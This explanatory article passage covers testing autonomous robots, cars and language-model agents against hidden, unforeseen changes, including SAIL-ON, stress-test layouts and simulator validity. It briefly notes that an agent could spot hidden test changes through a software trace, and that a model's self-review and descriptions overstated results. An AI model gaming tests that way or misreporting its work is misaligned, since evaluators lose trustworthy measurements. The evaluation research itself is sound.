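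One model writes a layout of tiles and obstacles, another criticises it, and the first revises it. Hodge and colleagues used a separate model as the critic because the first had tended to approve its own work. The robot then attempts the revised layout 50 times in the simulator. If it succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, hits obstacles more than 24 times, or reaches under three quarters of the tiles on average, the program prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for a layout that differs from recent ones.

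The tests compared 512 layouts from this process with 512 from each of two random generators. In the layouts from the language models, the robot completed fewer runs, took longer paths and hit more obstacles. It did worst when obstacles were densely clustered near its starting point. It also failed to detect when it was boxed in, and either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle out of the way, which would be unsafe if the obstacle were a person.

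The comparison does not show why the language models' layouts were harder. The models usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most that the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. One random generator chose between one and ten obstacles, and the other chose between five and ten. A third generator that placed ten obstacles and twenty tiles at random would have shown how much of the effect came from their arrangement and how much from their number. Hodge and colleagues did not include one, nor did they compare their method with adaptive stress testing or another directed search.

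They judged the layouts using the critic model's comments, the simulator's measurements, and their own review of selected runs. No outside group rated whether the layouts were realistic. The measurements are more trustworthy than the models' descriptions. According to a note on one layout, the revision had cleared a path at the start, "improving reliability and reducing crash count". Collisions did fall from 144 to 89 over 50 runs, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. Another layout, described as blocking the most direct routes, caused no failures.

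### Changing the world without telling the developers

Developers who choose their own tests tend to choose events they have already thought about. In a hidden-novelty test, an independent team changes the environment and keeps the change secret, so neither the system nor its developers can prepare for it.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest programme of this kind, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten teams designed agents and six evaluated them, with a firewall between the two groups. The agents played games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, or recognised images and activities. If the game were chess, a hidden change might be that rooks and bishops swap starting places, or that captured pieces return after a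 delay.

In a typical trial, the agent first works in the normal environment. The evaluators then introduce a change at a point unknown to the agent and keep it in place. They run the same trial with an ordinary agent that cannot adapt. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the Monopoly tests, which drew on about 45 to 50 changes. Agents had to adapt within a few games and could not go offline to retrain. The evaluators still relied on good faith, since an agent could have detected the change from a technical trace in the software.

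The programme measured detection and response separately. A trial counts as correctly detected only if the agent reports a change after it happens and not before, so an agent that raises the alarm constantly scores nothing. Two ratios measure the response:

- the agent's performance after the change, divided by the ordinary agent's performance before it
- the agent's performance after the change, divided by the sum of both agents' performance after it.

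Suppose the ordinary agent, which can't adapt, wins 60% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the tested agent wins 45% after it. The first ratio is then 0.75 and the second is 0.6. The tested agent has not recovered to the normal level, but it wins more games after the change than the ordinary agent does.

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, published results for their Monopoly agent, which an independent team had evaluated against three standard opponents:

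| Hidden change | Correctly detected | Games won | Games won by the best other team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New kinds of object or action, easy | 40% | 71% | 58% |
| New kinds of object or action, medium | 47% | 65% | 62% |
| New kinds of object or action, hard | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed values such as rents, easy | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Changed values, medium | 90% | 94% | 69% |
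| Changed values, hard | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed layout, easy | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| Changed layout, medium | 32% | 78% | 51% |
| Changed layout, hard | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent detected only a third of the hard layout changes and still won more games than in normal play. With hard new objects or actions, it detected nearly half but won just 29% of games, hardly more than the 25% expected among four equal players. Detecting a change and responding well to it are different abilities. Holder and colleagues draw the same lesson from the whole programme, in which some agents did well without adapting because their approach did not depend on the detail that had changed. Similarly, a car that always drives slowly enough to stop within the road it has confirmed doesn't need to recognise a flood.

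The table also supports another of their lessons, that nobody has found a clear way to predict how difficult a change will be. The agent won more games after "medium" changes of value than after "easy" ones, and its results for layout changes were in the reverse of the order the labels suggest. An evaluator who wants to claim that a car has passed a hard test likewise has no clear way to tell in advance how hard the test will be.

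Keeping the test changes secret makes results harder to explain and check. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues could not explain the collapse to 29% because they did not know which changes their agent had faced, and Holder and colleagues note that peer reviewers have difficulty checking such results. The evaluators partly addressed this by occasionally releasing small sets of changes they had already used, but they then had to rely on new ones.

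A game also has a clear winner, whereas a safe response may mean giving up the task. SAIL-ON's military scenario partly allowed for this. According to *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scored 1 for completing its mission, 0.5 for accurately detecting the change and aborting, and 0 for failing. A driverless taxi would need different scores, because stopping safely before a flood may be the best possible result.

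*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language-model agents on software tasks that they carry out by typing commands. A program found and changed something that a successful solution had relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, without telling the agent or altering the task itself. The researchers kept a change only if the original solution then failed and an adapted one succeeded. This check, which Hodge and colleagues' layouts lacked, ensured that the agent could still have completed the task.

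Average success fell from 84% to 53% on the largest set of tasks, and from 64% to 38% and from 56% to 40% on the other two. Success on the normal tasks did not reliably predict the size of the drop. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% to 61.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%. Agents often saw signs of the change but failed to work out the cause, and weaker ones repeated the approach that had just failed.

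Singh and colleagues also ran the tasks with the change stated in the instructions, which recovered a substantial part of the lost performance. This method would also work well for the flooded road. Testers could run the same flood twice, once normally and once with "deep water ahead" written directly into the car's belief state. Comparing the two runs would show whether engineers need to repair the car's perception or its choices.

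The researchers deliberately selected changes that defeat the usual solution, so the drops do not estimate how often agents fail in everyday use. They also used GPT-5.5 to create the changes, tested it as one of the seven agents, and kept only tasks that it had solved at least once, which may have favoured it. When they trained agents on thousands of changed tasks, performance on unseen changes improved. This is encouraging, but the same program had written many of the changes used in training and testing, so the result is weaker evidence about surprises from other sources than a test by a separate team would be.

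### From the simulator to the road

Most of these tests take place in software because testers can't flood a public road 3,000 times while traffic is using it. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues list the advantages of simulation: tests can start before the car exists, rare or dangerous events are easy to create, and coverage grows quickly. But every simulator is a model, so its developers have to show that it represents reality well enough.

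The effect of a simulator error depends on the scenario. The car in the earlier example needs 65.4 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Suppose the simulated car detects still water at 75 metres and the real one at 60. The simulated car stops in time, but the real one drives into the water. If the distances were 150 and 120 metres, the simulator would be wrong by the same proportion, but both cars would stop. Small errors therefore matter most near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which is where a search for edge cases concentrates.

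Running more simulations does not remove such an error. A million simulated floods without a failure would put the failure rate in the simulator below about three in a million, but the real car would still enter the water. A simulated success therefore needs much stronger support than a simulated failure, which engineers can check on a test track. This makes simulated failures useful even if the simulator is crude. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-fidelity simulation exposed faults in a robot's navigation software.

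Teams can get some of that support by running the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track, and comparing when the car detects the water, when it brakes and where it stops. They can also use in-the-loop simulation, in which real components supply the input. For example, they could use a real camera and the car's own computer to measure how long the software takes, though a camera pointed at a screen does not receive the reflections of real water.

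SACE spreads its requirements for this evidence over four activities:

| Activity | What developers must do | Example for the flooded road |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Show that the system carries out its minimum risk strategy outside its operating domain | Runs in which the car meets deep water and stops clear of it |
| 28 | Choose testing, formal verification or both, and justify how the parts work together | Proof for the decision program, simulation for many floods, a track for braking |
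| 29 | Plan the activities and justify their coverage and the test environment | Reasons for the chosen depths, light and traffic, and a comparison of simulated with real water |
| 30 | Carry out the plan, compare the results with the safety requirements and log everything | A record that the car failed at dusk, what engineers changed, and who repeated the test |

Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the tests cover every safety requirement, the operating scenarios, edge cases, and enough features of the operating domain and combinations of them. They don't say how many are enough, and they acknowledge that justifying the level of coverage is a major challenge. Hodge and colleagues, at the same university, say that SACE encourages simulation but gives little guidance on how to do it.

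The verification guidance is least suited to unforeseen events. Activity 26 refers developers to the verification stage for its methods, but that stage's stated purpose is to show that the system meets its requirements within the defined operating context. Its coverage questions start from a description of the operating domain, which leaves out conditions beyond that domain. A team testing a car's response to floods outside its domain therefore has to make its own list of outside conditions.

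None of the four activities requires hiding tests from the developers. A company could do this and still follow the guidance by asking an outside group to choose some of the conditions for Activity 26 and reveal them only after the software version is frozen. The group would also have to include ordinary drives, so that a car that stops for everything does not pass.
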